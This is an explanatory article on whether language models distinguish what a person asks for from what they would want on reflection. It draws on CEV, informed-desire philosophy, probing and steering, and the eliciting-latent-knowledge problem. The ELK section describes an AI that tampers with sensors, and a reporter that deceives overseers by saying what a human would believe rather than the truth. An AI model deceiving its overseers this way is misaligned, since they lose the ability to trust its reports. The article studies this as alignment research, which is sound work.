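# Whether language models represent what a person would want on reflection, as distinct from what the person asks for

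## Requests, purposes and reflective wants

A language model is a program trained first to predict text and then to answer people's requests. The words of a request can differ from the purpose behind it, and both can differ from what the person would want after learning more and thinking it over. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, study whether models internally distinguish these three things and whether the distinction affects their answers. The question matters for everyday assistants, which may follow a request to the letter and leave the person worse off. It also matters for proposals to have a far more capable AI take its goals from what it has learned about what people would want.

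### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B, and the person he asks knows it. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but would not help him.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it contains a diamond, which is in box B. Yudkowsky gave several explanations of why Fred's request differs from what he wants. Fred would be disappointed on opening box A, and would predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. These explanations agree in Fred's case, but they can conflict. If diamonds turned out to bore him, box B would disappoint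 him too, even though he would have chosen it with the right information. A test that grades advice by later regret could therefore mark down an answer that a test based on informed choice would pass.

Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his decision, and used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Two words are enough for Fred. Most requests to a language model need five:

- The **literal request** is what the words ask for, taken at face value. Fred asks for box A.
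- The **communicative intent** is what the person is trying to get by sending the message. Fred is simply trying to get someone to hand him a box, but people also send messages to get praise, sympathy or an argument.
- The **underlying goal** is the outcome that the person hopes the request will bring about, stated or not. For Fred it is having the diamond.
- A **need or interest** is something that is good for the person, whether they want it or not. Nothing in the story shows that Fred needs a diamond.
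- The **reflective want** is what the person would endorse wanting if better informed and after thinking it over. For Fred this is box B, unless thinking it over puts him off diamonds.

These can differ widely even in an everyday request. A woman writes a resignation letter at eleven at night, pastes it into a chatbot and asks, "Does this read all right?" Taken literally, she has asked about the prose, and "Yes, it is clear and polite" is a complete answer. But she may already know that she writes clearly and be asking because she wants encouragement to send it. Her underlying goal is to get away from a manager who belittles her. She doesn't know that the manager is leaving next month, so she could achieve that goal by waiting a few weeks. Her interests include her salary and the sick pay that will cover an operation in the spring. Her reflective want is harder to guess. If she knew about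 the manager and had time to think, she might want to stay. Or she might realize that the manager was never the main problem and that she wants to retrain as a nurse, in which case she would endorse sending the letter despite the lost salary and sick pay.

The chatbot has only the letter and a five-word question. Neither reveals that the manager is leaving, and the chatbot could easily be wrong about the rest. A sensible reply might answer the question about the prose and ask whether she has another job lined up. Even that reply requires the chatbot to treat the letter as a means to an end.

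### Extrapolated volition

Fred remains recognisably the same person when he learns one missing fact. Yudkowsky then asked what a different Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want the code of a safe AI to look like. This Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. He would also write different programs depending on how his future unfolded. Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated want to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would first need long education and argument. At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. He used "spread" for cases where the extrapolation has no single predictable result, and "muddle" for cases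 where the person's wants contradict each other.

He then proposed a goal for a very powerful AI, which he called the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. This is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we hope to be, and had grown up more together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they converge across people. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists similar conditions in plainer terms. People would know everything the AI knew, be able to consider all the arguments, and have full self-knowledge and better self-control. Applying these conditions to one person gives that person's extrapolated volition, which extends the reflective want by assuming more knowledge, more thought and some change of character.

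A change of character can affect what a person would want on reflection, separately from any correction of their factual beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. This is a rationalisation, and Fred's real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Correcting his factual beliefs about Steve might not change his decision, but following his own wish to be less hateful would, so Yudkowsky did not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

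Yudkowsky also warned that a friend should not extrapolate a person's wants past the point where that person would readily agree, because humans are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thought that different precautions would apply to something with the powers of a genie. An assistant that advises on a resignation letter is in the friend's position, so the short-distance cases are the relevant ones.

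### Where the idea of a reflective want comes from

The wish to be rid of one's own hatred is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is for a thing or action, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants theTHE second desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt called this last kind of desire a second-order volition and thought it essential to being a person. *Recommended Selves*, by the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), gives the milder case of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She goes to work every day, so in one sense she wants to be a lawyer, but she does not endorse that want. An assistant that learned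 her preferences from her working hours would miss her lack of endorsement.

A second line of philosophy ties a person's good to what the person would want if informed, because people want some things out of ignorance, like someone who reaches for a glass of bleach believing it is water. Several philosophers have held this view. Henry Sidgwick had a version of it in 1874, and John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave others. crazy88, co-author of a LessWrong post about these theories and extrapolated volition, explained why the simplest version fails. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of the same person already knows and has no desire to look it up. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser and asking what it would want the actual self to want.

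David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. One objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many informed versions of them rather than a single adviser, and these may disagree. Another is that some lives can only be judged by living them. An adviser would have to live each in turn, forgetting the previous one each time to avoid bias, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubted that anyone could judge fairly after that, or even stay sane. He also worried that an adviser used to a far less limited life might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

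Connie Rosati, as summarised in a review by Norlin (1995), questioned why the adviser's wishes should matter to the person being advised. If someone hurts friends by freely pointing out their faults, the adviser needs empathy to grasp the effect on those friends. But if the person has no empathy, it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should carry any weight with them, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would pick. Rosati also doubted that the adviser is coherent. Appreciating from the inside both a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful obtuseness takes two different characters, and someone who could switch freely between them might have no character left with which to prefer one.

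These objections seriously weaken the idea of a fully informed self, but they matter much less for the woman with the letter, who needs two or three facts and a night's sleep. Norlin made a similar point in reply to Rosati, whose arguments are aimed at accounts in which the adviser knows everything about the options. Norlin suggested that Rosati might accept an account in which the person knows only what that person is capable of knowing. crazy88 added that an AI needs a method that estimates what a person values with reasonable accuracy, not a definition of the person's good that holds in every conceivable case. Such a method could, for instance, simulate several future versions of the person and let them vote. The modest version is also easier to test, because researchers can give people information, wait, and ask them again. No one can give a person full information, so no experiment could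 check a model's guess about what a fully informed person would want.

A different challenge applies to the modest version too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reviewed decades of work in psychology and economics and concluded that people often build their preferences in the course of choosing, talking and answering questions. In a well-known experiment, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when its odds were described as a chance of survival than as a risk of death. If preferences are built this way, two honest ways of informing the same person could leave them with different reflective wants. Brown's lawyer might never have wanted to paint until a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. For weakly held preferences, then, it may be right for a model to represent a range of possible wants, which is Yudkowsky's spread applied to a single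 conversation. An assistant that predicts a change of mind and then argues for it also risks circularity, because its argument helps make the prediction come true.

### What developers aim at

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguished six main candidates for what an AI system should follow. The table lists each candidate with one difficulty he raised and the nearest of the five terms above.

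| Target | What the AI does | A difficulty | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for | Literal request |
| Expressed intentions | What the person intends it to do | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful | Communicative intent, underlying goal |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and learn to expect little | None |
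| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Information and sound reasoning are compatible with harmful ends | Reflective want |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | What benefits one person may wrong another | Need or interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose | None |

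Revealed preferences have no counterpart among the five because they are a kind of evidence, and a weak kind. Gabriel pointed to a machine learning result that any observed behaviour is optimal for many different goals. Fred could have chosen box A because he wants a diamond and guessed wrong, or because he likes box A. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which without knowing what Fred believes. Much the same is true of momentary approval, meaning how a person rates an answer before seeing its results, and people sometimes approve of advice they later regret. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which takes up Gabriel's list, describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target, but notes that existing efforts still rely heavily on them.

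Gabriel favoured principles over informed preferences. These principles would leave people room to direct the AI and limit what it may do to them and to others. His view concerns what an AI should do, not whether a model can identify what a person would want on reflection. A developer who rejects reflective wants as a target may still want the model to detect when a person's reflective want differs from their request.

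Developers already write such distinctions into their instructions for models. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about how they should behave. It lists what Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. The first item is the person's immediate desires, read neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. The second is the person's final goals. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, though it need not fix them. The third is "background desiderata", which are standards the person might not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. The last two are the person's autonomy and their wellbeing, including their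 long-term flourishing.

In the document, Askell and colleagues apply the reflective want more narrowly, to reliance on the model. They consider reliance acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and can rely on Claude for it. The case is different if they have said that they want to improve their own skills. But Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. These are aims, and although Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, it cautions that Claude's outputs might not always meet them.

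OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives more weight to people's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models should follow the letter and spirit of a ranked chain of instructions from the company, developers and users, and use "best guess" defaults where nobody has stated a preference. The company does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity as a goal of their own. However, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, did include working to understand the user's goals and giving critical feedback.

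### Looking inside a model

Both companies assume in their documents that a model can pick up more from a message than the person explicitly asks for. One way to check is to look at the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the vector at each position, using information from earlier positions in the text. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. It typically has thousands of entries, few of which mean anything to a human reader on their own.

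Researchers read hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier that they train for the purpose. To build one for communicative intent, they might collect a thousand messages from people who share their own writing, half of them hoping for praise and half for criticism. They run every message through the model and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer, often at the last token. Then they fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that

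p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out close to 1 for the messages that seek praise and close to 0 for the others. Here w · h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change. What counts is how often the probe is right on messages that it did not see in training.

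A probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent what the person wants. If the people hoping for praise used more exclamation marks, the probe may have learned to detect exclamation marks. Careful studies therefore compare the probe with a classifier given only the words, and test it on new topics and phrasings. A large, flexible probe might also compute the answer itself from other information in the hidden state, so researchers usually keep probes simple. A low score shows only that this kind of probe found nothing at that layer and position.

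Steering tests whether a pattern in the hidden states affects what the model writes. The researcher picks a vector v, often the average hidden state for one group of messages minus the average for the other, and adds a multiple of it while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector is added. If adding the "seeks praise" vector makes the model's feedback warmer, and adding a random vector of the same length does not, then that direction has some influence on the feedback. This result is weaker evidence about normal use, because adding a vector can put the model into states that no ordinary message would produce. A complementary test is to remove the direction from the hidden states and check whether the model stops adjusting its answers to the sender.

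### Three questions in one

The question "Does the model represent what the person would want?" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that answers it in one sense may not answer it in the others.

A probe tests whether a classifier can recover a person's purpose or reflective want from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it reads the person's message. For the woman with the letter, the classifier would have to recover her wish to escape her manager, or her likely second thoughts.

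**Is the goal represented separately from the request?** Requests and goals are correlated in ordinary text. Most people who ask how to resign want to leave their jobs, so a probe for the goal could score well by detecting the request alone. To rule this out, researchers can pair the same question with different backgrounds, so that one sender wants to leave and another wants to frighten an employer into a pay rise. They can also have people pursue the same goal through different requests. If a probe still finds the goal when the wording of the request is fixed, it is detecting more than the request. The same test applies to the goal and the reflective want, but it is harder to pass because the two usually agree, and only cases where they differ can show whether a model represents them separately.

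A model may represent what a person would want on reflection and still answer the literal request. Researchers can test whether the model uses this information by steering or removing the internal representation. They can also change the background while keeping the question the same, and see whether the answer changes as it should. If the model has the information but doesn't use it, further training might teach it to, whereas if the information is absent, the developer has to supply it or train the model to ask.

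All three tests need examples in which someone already knows the right answer, and these get scarcer along the list of five, from the literal request to the reflective want. The literal request is in the message itself. Senders can report their intent and their goal, or researchers can write messages with a goal in mind. Researchers can't observe a reflective want directly, so they have to inform people and let them think, wait and ask whether people regret what they did, or have another model simulate the outcome. Each substitute measures something slightly different.

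## Aiming an AI at its own model of what a person would want

A system that predicts people well must contain a lot of information about what they want, and several alignment researchers have proposed using that information directly. A developer would find a person's values inside the system and make them its goal, instead of writing them down. This would give developers a way to attempt Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The proposal depends on the system representing what a person would want on reflection separately from what they request and what they would say if asked.

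### The proposal and its variants

The first of the procedure's three steps is to train a system to predict people, and training a language model on text already does something like this. According to the persona selection model, an account of AI assistants that Anthropic published in 2026, such training produces a predictor that can simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant is one of them. A predictor would be better at continuing the diary of the woman with the resignation letter if it had some information about what she cares about and tends to regret.

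Next, the developer searches the system's world model, which is what it has learned about how the world and people work, for the part that represents what a person would want on reflection. In a language model, this might be a direction in the hidden states that a probe could read. The developer then makes that part the system's target, so the system chooses actions by how well they score on it.

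The simplest variant needs no tools for reading a network's internals. Oleg Trott (2024), in *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, proposed instructing a very good language model, in plain English, to do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted" it to do. The instruction refers to the person as they were before superintelligent AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating them later. Trott argued that a more capable model would understand the instruction better. It would recognise, for example, that no reasonable person wants an AI that obeys every law while it starves everyone.

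John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes a method in which the developer takes a trained predictor and trains a second learner on examples of what people want, giving it access to the predictor's internal states. If the predictor already has a compact representation of human values, the second learner can score well by using it. Wentworth put the chance of success at 10–20% if such a representation exists, and at about 10% overall.

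In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed setting a trained system's target by hand. He assumed that the system contains a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and looks for plans to achieve it. Researchers would find that process and the system's internal concept for a suitable target, then connect the two. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in the system's internal terms than "human values". If so, the easiest target to find would be close to a person's communicative intent or underlying goal, and could fall well short of what the person would want on reflection.

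Thane Ruthenis, in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), argued that researchers need to read only a system's world model, even if its plans and goals stay opaque. They could then train the system towards a concept they found there. Alternatively, they could keep only the world model and train a new decision-making component on top of it, which would avoid any bad goals the old one had picked up. With a better theory of intelligence, they might even write that component by hand. Ruthenis listed several possible targets, including human values and the more modest "Do What I Mean", a faithful reading of each command as the person intended it. Another target, an indirect pointer, is closer than these to extrapolated volition. It could be the process of moral philosophy by which people try to work out their values, which the AI would help to complete before acting on the result.

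### Information that is hard to point to

A model that predicts people well does not by itself give a developer a target. Wentworth asked readers to imagine a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would contain everything about their values, but nobody could aim an AI at those values without knowing which patterns of molecules make them up. He called this missing knowledge the embedding.

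The same is true of trees in a simulated forest, yet neural networks trained for prediction often have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant at a distance and drops details such as the pattern of the bark. Since real systems can't track every molecule, he expects many different systems to learn the same summaries. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

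His later comments on the post make that figure less encouraging. He was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values, which vary more between cultures. A model could therefore have clear concepts of the woman's salary, her manager and her operation, but not of how she would weigh them after a month's thought.

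There is a further difficulty in saying what a person's values are about. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) illustrates it with an idealised agent that chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for the things in the agent's model of the world, u for how much the agent values them, and E for the agent's expectation. Most of X is latent, meaning the agent infers it and never observes it directly. For instance, people care whether their friends are happy, but see only faces and messages. They want their friends to actually be happy, so an AI that fooled them about it would not give them what they want.

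In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide that the pictures hardly show, and the person ranks that world highly. They mark down other worlds where mass graves appear in news footage. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict the results. Some actions might not even fit their understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering would have made no sense to a premodern thinker.

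An AI that uses the person's world model inherits that person's mistakes, but if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may have no counterpart there. Wentworth's extreme case is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is his name for the task of matching a person's concepts to things in the world, or in another world model. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) adds that even with a perfect model of human judgement, an AI that searches for options that look good to people will find some that are not good.

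### Why the target has to be separate

Examples of what people want usually fit several concepts, and a learner tends to settle on the most readily available one. A review posted beneath *Alignment By Default* describes a companion who shares no language with you and points at two power outlets in turn. You would assume they mean "power outlets", and "places to keep a screwdriver away from" would not occur to you, even though both readings fit the examples equally well.

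The reviewer then separated two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after reflecting for a very long time, and the reviewer doubted that even ten examples would be enough to recognise it. The second is what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. A model trained on human language will certainly have this concept, and researchers could look for it by typing the words and seeing which neurons respond. But the reviewer called the ordinary concept a mess of contradictions, and expected an AI that maximised it to produce displays of virtue and little real improvement in the world.

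A good predictor of text is also likely to have concepts for what particular groups of people say about their values. Any of these could match a developer's examples better than the intended target does, especially if the examples come from asking people. Fred would have said "box A" if asked what he wanted, so an AI aimed at his answers would give him the empty box just as reliably as one aimed at his requests. If the model has no separate representation of what a person would want on reflection, a search for one will still return a substitute that looks right on most examples.

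### An illustrative example with 1,000 labels

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the woman with the resignation letter, such as whether she wants a blunter draft and whether she wants a reminder to check her sick pay. The developer wants the labels to record what she would endorse on reflection. The predictor contains two candidate representations, one for what she would endorse on reflection and one for what she would say if asked now. They agree on 950 questions and differ on 50. Overall, 5% of the labels are wrong.

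Suppose first that the errors are random, with each label having a 5% chance of being wrong whatever the question. On the 950 questions where the candidates agree, about 47.5 labels will be wrong and contradict both, so these questions can't help to choose between them. On the other 50, about 2.5 labels will be wrong and contradict "would endorse", while the 47.5 correct ones will contradict "would say". In total, "would endorse" contradicts about 50 labels and "would say" about 95. "Would say" could fit the labels as well as "would endorse" only if at least 25 of the 50 deciding labels were wrong, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁹.

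Now suppose that the labellers asked her and recorded her answers without slips. Her answers differ from what she would endorse on 50 questions, so the error rate is still 5%. But "would say" now matches every label, while "would endorse" contradicts 50. Collecting more labels in the same way would increase the wrong candidate's lead, which would reach 500 with 10,000 labels.

| How the labels go wrong | Labels contradicting "would endorse" | Labels contradicting "would say" | Better fit |
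|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips on 5% of all questions | About 50 | About 95 | "Would endorse" |
| All 50 deciding labels follow what she says | 50 | 0 | "Would say" |
| Half of the deciding labels follow what she says, no other errors | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| Labellers skip the 50 deciding questions, random slips elsewhere | About 48 | About 48 | Neither |

If a share q of the 50 deciding labels follows what she would say, "would endorse" leads by 50(1 − 2q), so it wins only when q is below one half. In the table's third row, only 2.5% of all labels are wrong, yet the lead is gone. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of labels can pick out the right target. That depends on how accurate the labels are where the candidates differ, and labellers find those questions hardest and may leave them out.

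The example also shows why it helps if the predictor already has a compact representation of the target. With random slips, the lead of 45 labels gives 45 × log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 191 bits, of evidence for "would endorse". A learner that prefers simple explanations would accept up to 191 bits of extra complexity for the better fit. That is about 24 characters of computer text, which may be enough to select a concept the predictor already has but is far too little to build a theory of the woman's considered wants from scratch. Real networks don't weigh bits explicitly, though another review beneath *Alignment By Default* makes the same argument in terms of learning theory. If the predictor's concepts make the target simple to express, a developer needs fewer labels to pick it out.

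A learner's third option is to model the labellers. If they make more mistakes late in the day, a system that predicts those mistakes will fit the labels better than either candidate. Wentworth recognised this problem and said the data would have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced it. He added that it might be impossible to meet both conditions.

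### Simulators and translators

Wrong labels are only part of the difficulty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a similar choice between two candidates in a setting where the right answer is a plain fact. An imaginary AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences would leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The predictor must contain information about the tampering, because forecasting the video requires it. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

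The plan is to train the reporter on easy cases that people can judge with confidence, and hope that it also answers hard ones honestly. However, two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give identical answers whenever people judge correctly, but if there were tampering that nobody could spot, the simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

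If the people who label the training cases make even one mistake, the simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces the mistake. With perfect labels the two fit equally well (the last row of the table), and the outcome depends on which one the training process favours.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would distinguish an honest reporter from one that simulates a human observer. They considered having one person tamper with the vault and then label the result, since that person knows what happened. A reporter could still pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. They then considered using AI assistants to teach the labellers as much science as possible. A reporter could simulate those better-informed people, and would fail only on tampering that even they couldn't understand. A later proposal rewarded reporters whose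 answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a simulator was expected to make less use of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations that a human would think possible, so its answers would vary with that state without being more honest.

For questions about wants, "what she would say" corresponds to the simulator. The parallel is imperfect, because a simulation of the woman after she has learned the relevant facts and thought them over is close to the target itself. A developer can therefore move from simulating her as she is to simulating her better informed, which makes her case easier than the diamond's in one respect. But her case is also harder, because there may be no fact about what she would want comparable to whether the diamond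 is in the vault.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful about overcoming mistakes in the data. They suggested penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and training a second AI to point out how a label might be wrong. Developers could also find the few labels that most influence whether the system learns the simulator, and recheck them more carefully. In the resignation letter example, this would mean finding the 50 deciding questions and spending the labelling budget on them. They thought the tie that occurs even when every label is correct was more likely to be a fundamental obstacle.

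### Behaviour does not fix preferences

Developers could do without labels if they could infer what people want from what they do. This is difficult because, as Gabriel notes in his discussion of revealed preferences, the same behaviour can be optimal for many goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that people act optimally, and proves that favouring simple explanations is not enough to determine what they want.

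A person's behaviour can be described as a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Explaining the policy means splitting it into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. Fred's choice of box A could be an ordinary wrong guess. It could also come from a perfectly rational Fred who wants box A, a perfectly irrational Fred who wants to avoid box A and always picks the worst option, or a Fred who wants nothing and picks box A by reflex. Each of the last three explanations can be extended to match everything Fred would ever do, so watching him for longer would not rule them out.

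Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the strange pairs either. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest complete description of x. Any pair (p, R) that explains the policy π is enough to compute it, so K(p, R) can't be much smaller than K(π). The strange pairs consist of the policy plus a short rule, such as "he wants to do exactly what he does". Their length is at most K(π) plus a small constant, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The ordinary explanation has to separate Fred's wants from his biases and false beliefs, and may well be longer.

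The usual reply is to add assumptions about how people think, as humans do when they interpret one another. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, agreed that people care about much more than their actions can show. He argued that human values have a structure that would let an AI predict the rest of a person's values from a limited sample. For instance, if someone wants a diamond to pay for an operation, an observer can infer something about how they would treat other ways of paying.

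A language model has another advantage, because its training text is full of people explaining why they acted and what they wish they had done. A model that has learned the ordinary assumptions about human motives in that text would have little trouble with Fred. But the text consists of what people say about their wants, including their rationalisations, so it helps rule out absurd explanations while further supporting the one that follows what people say.

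### More than one way to idealise a person

Even if an AI separated a person's wants from their mistakes, it would still have to decide how to improve on the person. One commenter on Trott's post collected earlier objections to this step. Richard Ngo wrote that "there is no canonical way to scale" a human up, so someone must choose which changes to make. Another writer, Marcello, pointed out that a person's mood on first hearing an argument may affect whether they come to trust it. Wei Dai argued that the same person would end up with different values after different life experiences.

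The commenters who replied in that discussion accepted much of this. One argued that an AI could choose at random among the many futures people would love and still do very well by present standards. Another thought that extrapolation would probably be stable for a while, say for someone twice as intelligent who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information. Beyond that there might be no single answer, so it would be sensible to stop at a moderate point. Another reply was that people already have preferences about how they change, such as being persuaded by evidence rather than exhaustion, and can use them to choose among ways of reflecting. The commenter who had collected the objections remained unconvinced, and expected the resulting values to be almost arbitrary and have little to do with the person's present ones.

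Christiano and colleagues proposed a procedure that leaves the choice with the person. A person today picks the possible version of themselves tomorrow whom they would most trust to decide for them. That version picks the next, and so on through a long chain. An AI predicts each choice, and the last version in the chain judges the AI's plans. The AI would need only good predictions about how people develop under conditions they accept, rather than a ready-made representation of what the person would want on reflection.

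The procedure remains open to manipulation that nobody notices. In their example, a marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads the viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer would see nothing wrong at any step. The suggested remedy is to compare many versions of the person whose lives looked equally good in advance. If only the version who saw the advertisement ends up valuing paperclips, the AI should distrust that conclusion. They called this their best guess and said it would need much more work.

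These disagreements matter less for the woman with the letter, who needs only a few facts. A developer could check whether the method makes a difference in her case by having the system predict her view twice, once if she learns of her manager's departure before talking to her sister and once if she learns of it afterwards.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) notes that a language model's training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so further training would force the model to extrapolate how its assistant character behaves at that level. The post argues that this extrapolation may not arrive at what humanity would want on reflection, because the two processes have different built-in tendencies. One reply was that people who chose how to make themselves superintelligent would have no example to copy either. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the two processes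 have the same tendencies. People who direct their own growth can at least stop when they dislike the direction.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Rob Bensinger summed up another objection in the title of his 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. An intelligent system may understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal that training gave it, just as a con artist understands what a victim wants and uses that knowledge against them.

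Matthew Barnett reopened the debate in 2023 with a post on what he called the historical value misspecification argument. He observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people and would give its judgements when asked. In his view this was good news about the problem of specifying human values, and earlier writers on AI risk should admit that the problem had proved easier than they suggested. Bensinger and Yudkowsky, among others, disagreed. They replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty lay in making it act on them. Barnett answered that his claim was about having a usable specification, not about motivation. If he was right, researchers could have made real progress on specifying a target without yet knowing how to make a system pursue it.

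One commenter on the post objected that Trott's plain-English instruction may fail with a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. Given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", such a model should continue with fiction, because no such factory exists and fiction is what would follow that title on the internet. Given an instruction to do what someone would have wanted, it should likewise produce the text most likely to come next, which need not be what the person would have wanted. Trott replied that one could describe humans just as dismissively, as clumps of molecules, and still find it useful to talk about their goals. The commenter answered that a faithful simulation of a person picking an apple does show an apple being picked, but a faithful prediction of internet text doesn't have to contain the truth. Developers now train their assistants to follow instructions, which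 partly answers the objection, but Trott's instruction then works only as well as that training.

Wentworth's plan to set the target by hand would deal with motivation directly if the system had a search process to redirect. Commenters on the post doubted that it would have one. One compared such a system to a chess engine, which gets much of its strength from shortcuts that only help it win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be useless and it would have to learn new ones. Wentworth replied that people take on new goals all the time. A colleague's recent jobs had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Another commenter came to accept that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected it to rely mostly on skills specific to its training. Present-day assistants also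 take on a wide range of tasks, which gives Wentworth's view some support but doesn't show that they have a single place where a researcher could change the goal.

### What the plan needs

The plan requires a system that represents what people would want on reflection. Accurate predictions of everyday choices are weak evidence that a system does this, since people mostly act on the wants they already have. Predicting how someone will change their mind is a more direct test, and models often fail it.

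That representation must be separate from the request and from what the person would say when asked. To check this, researchers need cases like the 50 in the example, with labels that don't simply repeat the person's first answer.

Developers must also be able to locate the model's information about what a person would want and connect it to the system's choices. This would be hard if the information were scattered. Ruthenis cited an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model wrote about the tower as though it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. If a model's information about a person's wants is scattered in the same way, changing one part could leave the rest unchanged.

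The hardest requirement is that the representation stay correct in situations no one has yet judged. A system that searches widely for high-scoring actions will tend to find unfamiliar ones, where its training labels are least informative and a small error in the target can matter most. For example, someone might one day offer to remove the woman's memories of her manager. Neither she nor anyone whose opinions appear in the training data has ever considered such an offer, so the developer would have no answer to check the system's prediction against.

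## Praise or criticism: reading a sender's intent from hidden states

If a model represents what people would want on reflection, it very likely also represents simpler things about them, such as whether someone who shares a piece of work wants praise or criticism. In July 2026, a solo researcher published an experiment that tested this in six small open-weight models. In all six, a probe could predict from the hidden states which response the sender wanted. Three of the models still often gave unwanted feedback.

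### Messages that end in the same words

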